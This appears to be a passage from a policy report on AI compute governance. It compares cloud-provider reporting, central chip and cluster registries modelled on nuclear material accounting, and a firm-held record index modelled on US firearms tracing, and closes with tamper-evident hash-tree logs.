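A larger problem, which better meters would not solve, is that developers use some of their rented computing power for experiments and repeated work, not for training the final model. Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times the computation that trains the model. On that estimate, the company's 2.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean a final model trained on between 0.5 and 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which might be under the EU threshold. The provider's total is only an upper limit on any single training run it hosted, so it is good reason to question the developer but can't by itself show that the developer broke a rule.

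### Telling training from other work

To narrow the estimate, the provider would have to know mainly whether the chips were training a model or doing inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Providers don't normally inspect customers' code or data, so Heim and colleagues looked for signals visible from outside.

| Signal | What it suggests | Can the provider collect it, and can the customer disguise it? |
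|---|---|---|
| Number of chips ordered and how they connect | Whether large-scale training is possible | Already collected; very hard to disguise |
| Chip-hours | Maximum size of the job | Already collected; very hard to disguise |
| Power draw over time | Possibly training or inference | Some providers collect it; disguise wastes a lot of computing power |
| Traffic between servers | Communication patterns typical of training | Some providers collect it; disguise could be costly |
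| How busy the chips' cores are | Steady in training, usually variable in inference | Collectable, but hard if the customer controls all the software |
| Number formats | AI or scientific computing | Unusual to collect for one customer; disguise has a moderate cost |
| Changes to the model's parameters in memory | Training | Not currently possible; hard to disguise |

The first two rows rule out most customers, because few order thousands of chips with fast connections between them. For the rest, Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing and use an automated classifier to check the declaration. Staff would follow up if the classifier's confidence was low. In six interviews, commercial providers indicated that they often already collected signals of this kind to improve their services.

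Heim and colleagues judged this "likely feasible", a more optimistic view than Egan and Heim had taken a year earlier, but the evidence is limited. Classifiers told AI jobs apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, on a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. However, the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more standardised software and fewer hardware set-ups than a commercial cloud would have.

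Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and its classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag 19 of the 20 training runs and 49 of the other 980 jobs, so more than two-thirds of the alerts would be wrong. A classifier like this could help staff choose which customers to question, but a provider shouldn't send its output straight to the government.

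Later work has mostly weakened the case for classification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that classification can work with cooperative customers, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs. Classification also becomes less accurate when a customer spreads training across providers. The paper also argues that power data alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. This is in some tension with earlier research, cited by Heim and colleagues, in which classifiers using only power data did well on a limited range of jobs.

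*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that number formats are unlikely to reliably distinguish training from inference, because some developers now use low-precision numbers to train large models as well as to run them. It describes monitoring memory for changes to a model's parameters as more promising, and estimates that this method could be ready in under three years.

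A reporting threshold for training compute could also miss a growing source of risk. Some systems perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, so a customer might do something dangerous by running a finished model with a lot of compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that such use, for instance to find security flaws in software, may not be unusual enough for providers to detect.

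### What chip sellers add

A cloud provider can report only on hardware it operates, and it may have reasons to leave some out. Chip sellers have an independent record of how much hardware the provider received. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sets out reporting duties for both: chip producers and sellers report chip transfers, and cloud providers report how much computing power developers use.

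Comparing chip sellers' reports with cloud providers' reports can reveal discrepancies that neither would show alone. If the seller's invoices show that a provider owns 10,000 H100s, the provider can't have rented out more than 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. If it reports 20 million, it must have got chips from somewhere else or made a mistake. If it reports 5 million, the chips may be idle, in use by the provider itself, or gone.

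Sellers lose track of chips that pass through middlemen. Avellar and Grunewald describe these middlemen as a few large distributors supplying a scattered network of small resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. A foreign reseller is liable under American law, but investigators may need its government's help to see its records.

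For this reason Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to tracing chips through invoices and shipping papers. They say a moderately resourced smuggler could forge documents or hide behind other companies, and they would use the method mainly to check direct sales by American firms. They give a medium rating to more thorough customer checks by sellers, which help screen a buyer before the sale but can't monitor what the buyer does afterwards. They based both ratings on judgement rather than tests.

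### How far the comparison with banks holds

Egan and Heim modelled their scheme on the rules against money laundering. American banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury, enforces these duties and analyses the reports.

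Much of this transfers easily to compute providers. Like banks, they deal with customers directly, keep accounts for their own purposes, and can refuse service. A provider can compare a customer's usage with the customer's stated purpose, much as a bank can notice when a small shop starts receiving large foreign payments. The provider's task should also be more manageable, because far fewer customers can afford a frontier training run than can open a bank account.

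The comparison with bank reporting is weaker on measurement. A bank knows the exact amount of a transfer, and a $10,000 reporting threshold means the same thing at every bank. A cloud provider has to estimate FLOP, and two providers that assume different utilisation rates could reach different totals for the same job. Customers can evade both systems by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones that fall below the threshold.

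Banks also report into a system that took decades to build. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets common standards and publishes lists of countries that fail to apply them. Another network connects 166 national financial intelligence units. Compute providers have no equivalent, and one may be hard to create. Most governments want to stop terrorist financing, but some may want to attract AI companies by requiring less reporting.

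Cost is another concern. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They expected a compute scheme to be much cheaper because it would affect only a handful of models at the time. But they expected the number of models to grow as training runs got larger, so the scheme would stay small only if the government kept raising the threshold.

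Privacy law may also be an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a 2024 argument by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that customer checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply in effect that their proposal mostly concerns large companies, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation restrict company data less than personal data. This reply works for chip-hours, but less well for the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners, which Egan and Heim's scheme would also collect.

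### Would customers move abroad?

If American providers check and report their customers, some customers may rent elsewhere. Egan and Heim concede that a scheme run by the United States alone could drive away customers who value privacy and eventually weaken the American cloud industry. Heim and colleagues add that the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. Foreign customers may also doubt that their data would stay private, since American courts and agencies can already compel providers to hand over information.

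Customers had few alternatives to American providers when Egan and Heim wrote. They cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run, and American technology companies own most of them. A reporting duty that applied to these companies wherever their data centres are would therefore cover a lot of foreign capacity. It would not cover Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* reports that China has a substantial share of the world's data-centre capacity outside the United States.

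Supporters have two main answers. One is to make reporting more acceptable to allies. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a German customer to the German government, which would then share some information with Washington. The other is to sell advanced chips only to countries or providers that apply the same checks. The November 2026 rule already does something like this, though only to find customers from restricted countries.

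*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international regulator require large providers everywhere to log each user's compute use and deny unverified users access above a threshold. This would prevent customers from avoiding the rules by switching providers only if nearly every country with large data centres joined.

Nobody has measured how many customers would move, and Heim and colleagues call for research on this. Leverage over chips also weakens as other countries make better ones. The objection is serious for any country acting alone, but it doesn't favour a central registry, because customers who want to avoid a government's attention would have just as much reason to avoid a registry.

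### Would firms report too much?

To protect themselves, firms may also send the government too many reports. Banking provides some evidence of this risk. American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. In 1985 they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Some of that increase came from banks starting to obey the law, so it does not prove over-reporting. But a firm that risks a large fine for a missed report, and no penalty for an unnecessary one, will probably file when in doubt.

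The amount of over-reporting depends on what triggers a report. A threshold in chip-hours leaves little doubt about whether to report a customer, but Egan and Heim's high-risk profile leaves much more, since it could include foreign internet addresses, large data transfers to a country of concern, or a director's current affiliation with a research institution there. Many legitimate AI companies would match at least one of these. A cautious compliance department would report them all, and a workload classifier with many false alarms would lead to more unnecessary reports.

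Asking providers to report only when they suspect something is meant to protect customers' privacy, but it may be the version most likely to produce defensive reports. Avellar and Grunewald's twice-yearly return avoids much of this because providers report the same figures for every customer above a set level of use. However, it also gives the government data on more customers who have done nothing wrong.

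A provider could still inflate its figures by assuming high utilisation. For the company with 10,000 H100s, assuming 100% would give 5.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the estimate at 40%. If the provider's report gives only the final number, an official can't tell why it is so high. The provider's report should therefore list the chip model, chip-hours and utilisation separately, and say whether the utilisation was measured or assumed.

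## The case for a separate central registry

Suppose a company buys 40,000 H100s from one server maker, 35,000 from another and, through a subsidiary, 30,000 from a third. Each seller has an accurate invoice, but none knows that the company owns 105,000 chips, enough for the kind of cluster that Biden's executive order was meant to find. Cloud providers have the same problem when a customer divides its work between them. Supporters of a central registry argue that somebody has to add these records together, and that only a database covering all the firms will show the total.

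This is a good argument, but it depends on the sellers identifying the buyer in the same way. If the third seller enters the subsidiary's name and nobody links it to the parent, the database will list two separate buyers, one with 75,000 chips and one with 30,000. So a registry needs staff who can check which companies own the buyers.

### Registries of chips

A proposed registry may list chips, large clusters, or models and training runs. Most of the detailed work is on chips. Sastry and colleagues describe an international ledger to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Officials could audit the ledger to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. Sastry and colleagues think the ledger could give governments precise information on how much computing power each company or country has, because so few firms make advanced chips.

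*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners for a narrower purpose. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips for signs of a forbidden training run. They would need a complete list to sample from, because otherwise the company could show them only some of its chips and train on the rest.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that reports from six companies would be enough to start a chip registry: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. These companies can easily track their transfers, and their reports would cover a large share of new chips up to the first sale. But the list leaves out server makers and small resellers, where records of chip transfers tend to break off.

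Several proposals from 2025 are international. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends two databases, one to record factories' production volumes and sales and another to track each chip's changes of ownership. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose first phase is a chip registry. Under the agreement, countries could import large quantities of advanced chips only if they complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency.

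*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further by combining comprehensive chip tracking with limits on how much computation anyone may use for training. It concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today. Malaysia's planned import records are much more modest, but its government has announced them.

### Registries of clusters and models

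A cluster registry would list large groups of connected chips and their owners. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, proposed one for the United States in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It was responding to BIS's September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports. The institute wanted the government to know who had the hardware to train a dangerous model, even if they had announced no plan to train one.

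Under this proposal, chip makers would report large purchases and identify the buyers, and data centres would report which chip models they have and how many of each. Owners of large clusters would report any significant resale. The registry would list the individual chips in each cluster, so it would also be partly a chip registry.

The institute used the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but suspected that it was too high. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. The institute suggested that 10¹⁹ might be better, since a cluster of that size would need about a quarter of a year to perform the same number of operations. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, it would need about 290 days. The lower threshold, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would therefore leave some margin for owners who use their chips more efficiently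 or combine several sites.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a database of its frontier models, because governments otherwise depend on what developers choose to tell them. For each model, developers would report the computation used to train and later improve it, the number of parameters, the type and origin of the training data, the hardware, and the results of safety tests. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year.

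McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration mainly through customers. A business that used a frontier model would have to check that the model was on a public list, while most of the other information stayed confidential. Developers that failed to register could also face fines, such as a percentage of their turnover. McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the registry itself, partly to build expertise. They warn against outsourcing, citing the American aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to certify parts of Boeing's own aircraft.

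Because developers have to register only before public deployment, this design would miss a very large model that a company trained and used only internally, even though training it took just as much computing power. The registry would also take the compute figure from the developer, which is the same problem the EU's notifications have.

A registry of training runs could include models that never reach the public. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one in which data-centre operators log each job's size, model and project. It warns that an operator could probably fake such a log, because nobody would re-run the work to check it, and that an adversary could enter one large job as several small ones.

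Shavit proposes a "training transcript" containing the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors could test a transcript by repeating short stretches of the training and comparing the results, although Shavit says reliable ways to detect fakes still need to be developed. Even under this fairly intrusive scheme, the most detailed records would stay with the developer, which would give inspectors only a hash of the transcript, a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

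The three kinds of registry would be most useful together. The Future of Life Institute also wanted developers to report which hardware they used for each large training run, and this would supply the link between chips and models that current law lacks. Suppose a developer reports a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a registered cluster of 40,000 H100s that it used for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have performed about 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an official could ask what the other 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP were for.

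However, the developer might have a good explanation, such as experiments. The total is about 2.7 times the reported run, which is within Egan and Heim's range of two to four. The linked registries would give the official a reason to question the developer, but they would not show that it had hidden a second model.

### How a chip registry would follow a chip

No country has a registry that tracks AI chips from manufacture to disposal. The procedure below combines the proposals by Shavit, Belfield, Sastry and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

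1. **Manufacture.** The factory reports how many chips it has made and registers an identifier for each. Inspectors can check the total by monitoring production lines. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips of the necessary generation.
2. **Packaging.** The silicon goes to other firms for cutting and assembly. Each firm records what it receives and passes on, and the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.
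3. **First owner.** The seller reports the sale, and the buyer registers the identifiers of the chips that arrive.
4. **Resale.** The old owner reports the transfer and the new owner confirms it.
5. **Change of site.** The owner updates the location. If the chip crosses a border, customs officers can compare the shipment with the registry.
6. **Destruction.** The owner reports that the chip has broken or that someone has scrapped it. If one owner loses a large number of chips, officials investigate.
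7. **Inspection.** Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the owner to produce those chips.

Giving each chip a reliable identifier is difficult. Many chips already have a serial number that inspectors can read from the outside or through software, but a smuggler has a reason to alter it. Sastry and colleagues call it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. One idea is a "physically unclonable function", which identifies each chip by tiny irregularities from its manufacture.

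Reports of chips moving between sites are probably the least reliable. A sale involves two parties, so the registry can get a report from each and compare them to find errors and omissions. When a company moves chips between its own buildings in the same country, there is no buyer, invoice or customs form, so the registry depends entirely on the owner's report until an inspector visits.

If an owner sells chips without reporting it, the registry at first still lists them under the old owner's name. The sale is discovered when the new owner tries to register the chips, customs officers find them, or an inspector asks the old owner to produce them. Under Belfield's "chain of custody", the last recorded holder is then responsible for the diversion. This gives honest sellers a good reason to report promptly, because the report ends their responsibility for the chips.

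*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests several penalties. Customs agencies could seize unregistered chips, governments could bar the firm from further exports or imports, and suppliers could refuse to update the chips' firmware (the basic software that runs them). Withholding updates would do more harm to a data centre meant to operate for years than to someone who needed the chips for a single training run.

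### A worked balance

A registry lets officials draw up a balance of chips, much as an accountant does with money. Suppose manufacturers ship 100,000 H100s in one quarter:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped by manufacturers | 100,000 |
| Registered by buyers | 94,000 |
| In transit, according to shipping papers | 4,000 |
| Unexplained | 2,000 |

The unexplained 2%, or 2,000 H100s, is a lot of computing power. These chips have an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million, more than two and a half times the American licence threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 146 days, but they would need four years to reach 10²⁶.

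If the registry has identifiers, officials also know which 2,000 chips are missing and who had them last. They might find that 1,600 of the chips went through the same distributor and start their investigation there. No single manufacturer or buyer could work this out from its own files. Reports that give only quantities, like the monthly ones to BIS, are much less useful here, because the total still balances if one buyer registers 500 chips too many and another fails to register 500.

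Officials cannot tell from the balance why the chips are missing. Smugglers may have them, but they may equally be in a warehouse, or a buyer may have sent its form late or mistyped the identifiers. Officials also need a time limit for chips in transit, since smugglers could otherwise leave chips in that category indefinitely. If none of the 4,000 chips in transit had arrived after, say, 60 days, officials should raise the unexplained total to 6,000.

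A more serious problem is that the 94,000 registered chips may not be at their registered locations. A buyer could register its chips, then sell them secretly and leave the balance unchanged. Only an inspection would reveal this, but inspectors would not need to see every chip. The table shows how many of the 94,000 they would have to check at random for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, provided owners could not predict the selection or substitute other chips.

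| Registered chips that are actually gone | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | about 110 |
| 758 (just over the US licence threshold) | about 285 |
| 100 | more than 2,100 |

Random inspections can therefore detect large diversions cheaply, but detecting small ones is expensive. This makes them better suited to a registry meant to find frontier-scale clusters than to enforcing export controls against someone who needs a few racks.

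Inspecting chips for evidence of forbidden training would take more work. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. The number of inspectors rises in proportion to the world's stock of chips, so 30 million chips would require about 700. The scheme also needs chips that regularly save evidence of their activity, which would require new firmware and, for some chips, better security hardware.

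Even a registry that accounted for every chip would not show who uses them. If a registered owner in Malaysia rents out 10,000 chips, the registry lists them under the owner's name whether the customer is a local bank or a Chinese AI company. The registry would still need cloud providers' customer records to identify the customer.

### How nuclear material accounting works

Supporters of chip registries often compare them to the safeguards system for nuclear material. Governments use safeguards to check that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to make weapons. In countries that have accepted these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency collects information and sends inspectors.

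Accounting for nuclear material starts at the facility. According to Shoemaker's *DOE/NRC Form 742C, Physical Inventory Listing*, every organisation in the United States licensed to hold certain nuclear materials must report what it has received, produced, possessed, transferred, consumed, disposed of or lost. Apart from "consumed", this list would work for chips almost unchanged.

Countries then report to the IAEA. A model document, *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*, lists three kinds of report. An inventory change report covers material moving in and out, a physical inventory listing covers the material on hand, and a material balance report combines the two. The American regulation on *Accounting reports* (1980) requires the balance to be based on a physical inventory of the material "actually present". Facilities may correct their reports later, so not every early discrepancy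 counts as a violation.

The calculation for each "material balance area", a defined part of a facility or site, is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Both terms appear in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Instructions for the Preparation and Distribution of Material Status Reports* (2018). The same calculation works for a data centre. If it starts the year with 10,000 chips, buys 2,000 and sells 500, it should end with 11,500. If staff count 11,400, 100 are unaccounted for.

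A chip registry would also need to start with a count of existing chips. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes an "initial report", in which a country declares the nuclear material it has. Without an equivalent for chips, the registry would cover only new sales. Shavit noted in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to find.

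The nuclear system is a precedent for central reporting, but not for replacing the firms' own records. Nuclear facilities have to know what is in each store and container, and the central accounts depend on this. A government that copied the system would therefore still need firms to keep the primary records, and would have to pay people to compare them with the registry.

### How chips differ from uranium

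Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because anyone can count them. Facilities have to measure nuclear material, and measurements are never exact. When the material moves between American facilities, the shipper and the receiver may report different weights, as an American team explained in corrections to a report by the Russian Federation Ministry of Atomic Energy. A small difference may be only measurement error. But if a seller reports 500 chips and the buyer reports 480 for the same sale, at least one of them has made a mistake or is lying.

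The AI chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear supply industry. Belfield cites figures of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment and material that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in AI chip production have one to three. And chips go out of date within a few years, so an untracked stock gradually becomes less useful for frontier training.

Other differences make chips harder to track. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that manufacturers produce millions of chips each year, and that chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. People can also use chips from another country over a network, so a chip's location is weak evidence of who benefits from it. Inspectors can measure whether uranium has been enriched, but an ordinary chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before.

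Nuclear inspections also have a legal basis that chip inspections lack. Most countries have accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. A national chip registry could require reports from domestic firms and perhaps from foreign buyers as a condition of sale, but its inspectors could visit a foreign data centre only with permission.

### Would a registry create a black market?

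A registry gives people who want to avoid attention a reason to look for unregistered chips. Belfield accepts that controls encourage people to smuggle chips, countries to make their own, and developers to find methods that need less computing power. The reply is that export controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments found relatively little diversion.

This works reasonably well for Chinese buyers, who already have to smuggle the best American chips, but less well for a buyer in Texas, who can currently buy as many as the market will supply without telling the government. A domestic registry would give some American buyers their first reason to prefer an unregistered chip. Belfield's September 2024 assessment of smuggling may also have been too optimistic, because the press had already reported that summer that dozens of vendors in China were openly advertising restricted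 processors.

A better reply is that the black market would have trouble finding new chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss "ghost chips", which a factory makes without registering them, and consider them unlikely because advanced factories are so hard to build. An existing factory could understate its output, but inspectors could put instruments on the production equipment or look for unexplained purchases of materials. Most new black-market chips would therefore have to come from registered stock, and each would be missing from what some owner is recorded as holding.

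That gap deters a large company with assets and a reputation. It does much less to deter a shell company that buys 2,000 chips, sells them and closes before an inspector arrives. The Future of Life Institute's proposal to identify buyers at the time of a large purchase would help, because officials could look into a new company with no data centre before it received the chips. Smugglers could respond by making many small purchases, for example by having 250 companies each buy one server of eight chips.

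The registry's designers would have to decide whether to record purchases of that size. Shavit would exempt individual buyers as long as they account for a small share of sales, and Sastry and colleagues ask whether governments could exempt small consumers to protect privacy. They also warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the information, and the database would be an attractive target for thieves. Exempting small purchases would reduce the intrusion, but it would give smugglers a legal way to collect chips outside the registry. A compromise would exempt a single server but require the seller to report any customer whose total purchases passed a limit. A smuggler with 250 companies could still stay under the limit unless officials found out that the companies had the same owner.

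## The case for leaving records with firms and giving the regulator an index

A registry of chips or clusters would put information that companies now guard separately into one database, where a single break-in could expose all of it. The third design tries to avoid this risk by leaving the full records with the firms that made them. The regulator holds only an index that lists each record, its date and the firm that holds it. If officials have grounds to look further, they request the record itself.

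For a server maker's sale of 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia, the two sides might hold the following:

| Regulator's index | Server maker's files |
|---|---|
| Record number and the server maker's name | Contract, invoice and price |
| Type of transaction and date | Delivery address and contact people |
| Codes for the buyer and the chips | Buyer's name, owners and customer checks |
| Hash (digital fingerprint) of the full record | The full record |

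If the index also included the quantity and TPP, officials could learn more without asking anyone. But it would then hold much of what BIS already receives in its monthly reports, and would be more like a central registry.

American export law already has about half of this design. Suppliers keep their own files on customer checks, and BIS's *§ 762.7 Producing and inspecting records* allows officials to ask anyone in the United States for the records that export rules make them keep, and to inspect and copy them free of charge. But BIS has no index, so officials have to know which exporter has the file they need before they can ask for it.

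### What a central database would give away

The main argument for an index is confidentiality. If a rival saw that an AI company had reserved 30,000 chips from March to June, it could guess when the company's next model was coming and how large it might be. Competing cloud providers could use a customer list to poach each other's biggest clients. Thieves could find out where new chips were, and a foreign government could work out which provider to hack to steal a model. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to protect models and training data from theft, and a leaked registry would make that harder.

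Some of this information is already public, since companies often announce their largest data centres, and a building that uses as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. Customers' names, and when and how much compute they used, are much easier to keep secret.

Hackers have broken into regulators' systems before. American facilities with dangerous chemicals used to report their stocks and security arrangements to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, an intruder accessed a device connected to the reporting system between 23 and 26 January 2024. The system held the amounts of chemicals at each site, security plans that could include the types of fences and alarms, and personal details of people whom facilities had submitted for terrorism checks. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers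 may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that the attacker used a flaw in products from Ivanti, an IT company.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. The agency had encrypted everything in the system and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, so supporters of a registry can fairly cite this case as evidence that good security limits the damage. In 2016, however, hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which firms file documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They stole unpublished earnings announcements, and traders used them to buy and sell shares before the news came out.

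Leaving records with firms limits the size of a breach but doesn't make breaches rarer. If ten firms each hold a tenth of the records, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in a year, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them loses its records. A registry with the same 2% chance would be breached less often but would lose everything at once, so the expected loss is 2% of the records a year in both cases. However, the firms need their own files even with a registry, so the registry adds its 2% to theirs. A complete set is also worth more to a thief than ten separate parts, because it shows each customer's total compute use.

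The index would need protection too. The regulator could issue each buyer a random code to use in place of its name, and store the list of codes and names on a separate system. All sellers would have to use the same code for the same buyer so that officials could connect their entries. An ordinary hash of the buyer's name would not hide it, because a thief could hash every company name in a public register and look for matches.

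### How the United States traces guns

Firearms tracing is the best working example of a government querying records that stay with firms, although it has no index. Since the Gun Control Act of 1968, licensed makers, importers and dealers have had to record the guns they acquire and sell. *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), recounts that from fiscal year 1979 Congress barred ATF from spending money on centralising dealers' records, and that in 1986 it prohibited a registry of firearms, their owners or transactions.

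A trace starts when police recover a gun. ATF's National Tracing Center uses the gun's markings to identify the maker or importer, and that firm looks up the wholesaler or dealer that bought it. The centre then follows the sales from firm to firm until it reaches the last known retail buyer. According to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), the centre may trace a gun only for a law enforcement agency with a genuine criminal investigation.

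The law gives each licensed firm 24 hours to answer a trace request, and a successful trace involves 3.5 firms on average. ATF (2025), in its replies to industry comments, put the average processing time at 9.3 days, compared with targets of 24 hours for urgent requests and seven days for routine ones. Even if every firm took the full 24 hours, the firms would account for only 3.5 of the 9.3 days, so most of the delay must come from elsewhere.

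ATF usually has to ask the firms one at a time, because it learns each firm's name from the previous one. With an index of chip transactions, an official could ask every recorded holder of a chip on the same day.

In fiscal year 2024, ATF conducted 614,995 traces and identified a purchaser in 464,325 of them, or about 75%. Urgent traces can be much faster than average. ATF says that after a gunman killed seven people at a 2022 parade in Highland Park, Illinois, a trace of the gun he left behind identified him as the original buyer, and authorities arrested him within hours.

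These are good results for a system with almost 128,000 licensed firms and individuals. A version for AI chips should be faster, since it would involve far fewer firms, nearly all with electronic records. But police start with a gun, whereas a compute regulator will seldom have a chip to start from, and a secret training run leaves no object to find. The regulator would need some other reason to ask firms for records, such as an index entry for an unusually large rental.

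A gun trace also ends at the last retail sale, because dealers' records don't cover private resales. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites a survey in which only 10.1% of prisoners had got their gun from a retail source. The retail buyer may still be a useful lead. A chip trace would likewise end wherever a smuggler resold chips without an invoice.

Querying a firm's records also doesn't correct errors in them. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 40,763 violations for failing to keep accurate, complete or timely records of firearms acquired and sold, more than for any other rule. ATF did 8,472 firearms compliance inspections that year. At that rate, it would inspect each licensee about once every 15 years. Leaving records with firms avoids copying errors, but someone still has to check the originals.

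### When the firm that holds the records closes

A gun dealer that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days. ATF scans them, and by June 2025 it had about 1.3 billion images. Staff can't search the images by a person's name or by the text on the page.

The United States relies heavily on this central archive to trace guns, even though it forbids a central registry of them. ATF reports that 48,319 traces in 2024 used closed dealers' records more than 20 years old, or about 21% of all traces involving closed dealers. That implies roughly 230,000 traces involved closed dealers, more than a third of the year's total.

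The archive is also controversial. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2016 that ATF had not always complied with the spending ban, although ATF notes that the audit cleared its system for closed dealers' records. In May 2026, ATF proposed requiring dealers to keep sales records for only 20 or 30 years, and deleting closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them. It hoped this would ease fears that the archive amounted to a registry.

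Everytown for Gun Safety's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026) objects that the change would allow dealers to destroy millions of important records and require ATF to do the same. NRA-ILA argues that only a small fraction of traces involve such old sales. ATF's figures on the age of the records behind each successful trace in fiscal year 2024 show how much depends on the limit:

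| If no record survived longer than | Successful traces lost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 217,733 | 47% |
| 10 years | 116,342 | 25% |
| 20 years | 49,920 | 11% |
| 30 years | 29,377 | 6% |

The actual losses would probably be smaller, because dealers may keep records longer than the law requires. When a 20-year limit last applied to dealers, their destruction of old records led ATF to close only 1,349 of the 528,058 traces it conducted in fiscal year 2021. But ATF was then keeping the records of out-of-business dealers indefinitely.

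Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, American chip exporters must keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export and any later re-export, transfer or diversion they know about. An exporter that shipped H100s in January 2023 and heard nothing more could therefore discard the records in January 2028, when some of the chips may be working in their second or third data centre. Chips go out of date much faster than guns, so a five-year limit would do less harm than the table suggests, but it would still make more sense to require firms to keep the records for as long as the chips are likely to be useful. Heim and colleagues cite similar laws that make communications companies keep data on customers' activities for a set time.

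A retention rule is little use against a shell company that sells its chips and dissolves. The usual remedy is escrow, in which firms regularly deposit an encrypted copy of their records with an independent custodian. The custodian releases the copy only if the firm closes or a court orders it. If the custodian and the regulator each held half of the decryption key, neither could read the records alone.

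Requiring escrow from every firm would bring back much of the duplication the index was meant to avoid, and some of the breach risk. A more sensible rule would require it only from firms likely to disappear, such as small resellers and new cloud companies, and let firms like Nvidia and Microsoft keep their own records.

### How to tell whether a firm has changed a record

A firm under investigation may want to edit a record before handing it over. With a tamper-evident log, the regulator can detect such an edit even though it has never seen the original. The method works as follows:

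1. The firm runs each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. If anyone changes a single digit in the record, the hash comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two records with the same hash.
2. The firm joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs and hashes the results, and continues until only one hash is left. This is the "root" of what computer scientists call a hash tree or Merkle tree.
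3. The firm publishes the root or sends it to the regulator, perhaps once a day.
4. When the regulator later asks for a record, the firm sends it with an "inclusion proof". This consists of the few other hashes that the regulator needs to recalculate the root. If the result matches the root that the firm sent earlier, the record is unchanged.

For a log with four records, A, B, C and D, and a hash function H, the calculation is:

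root = H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

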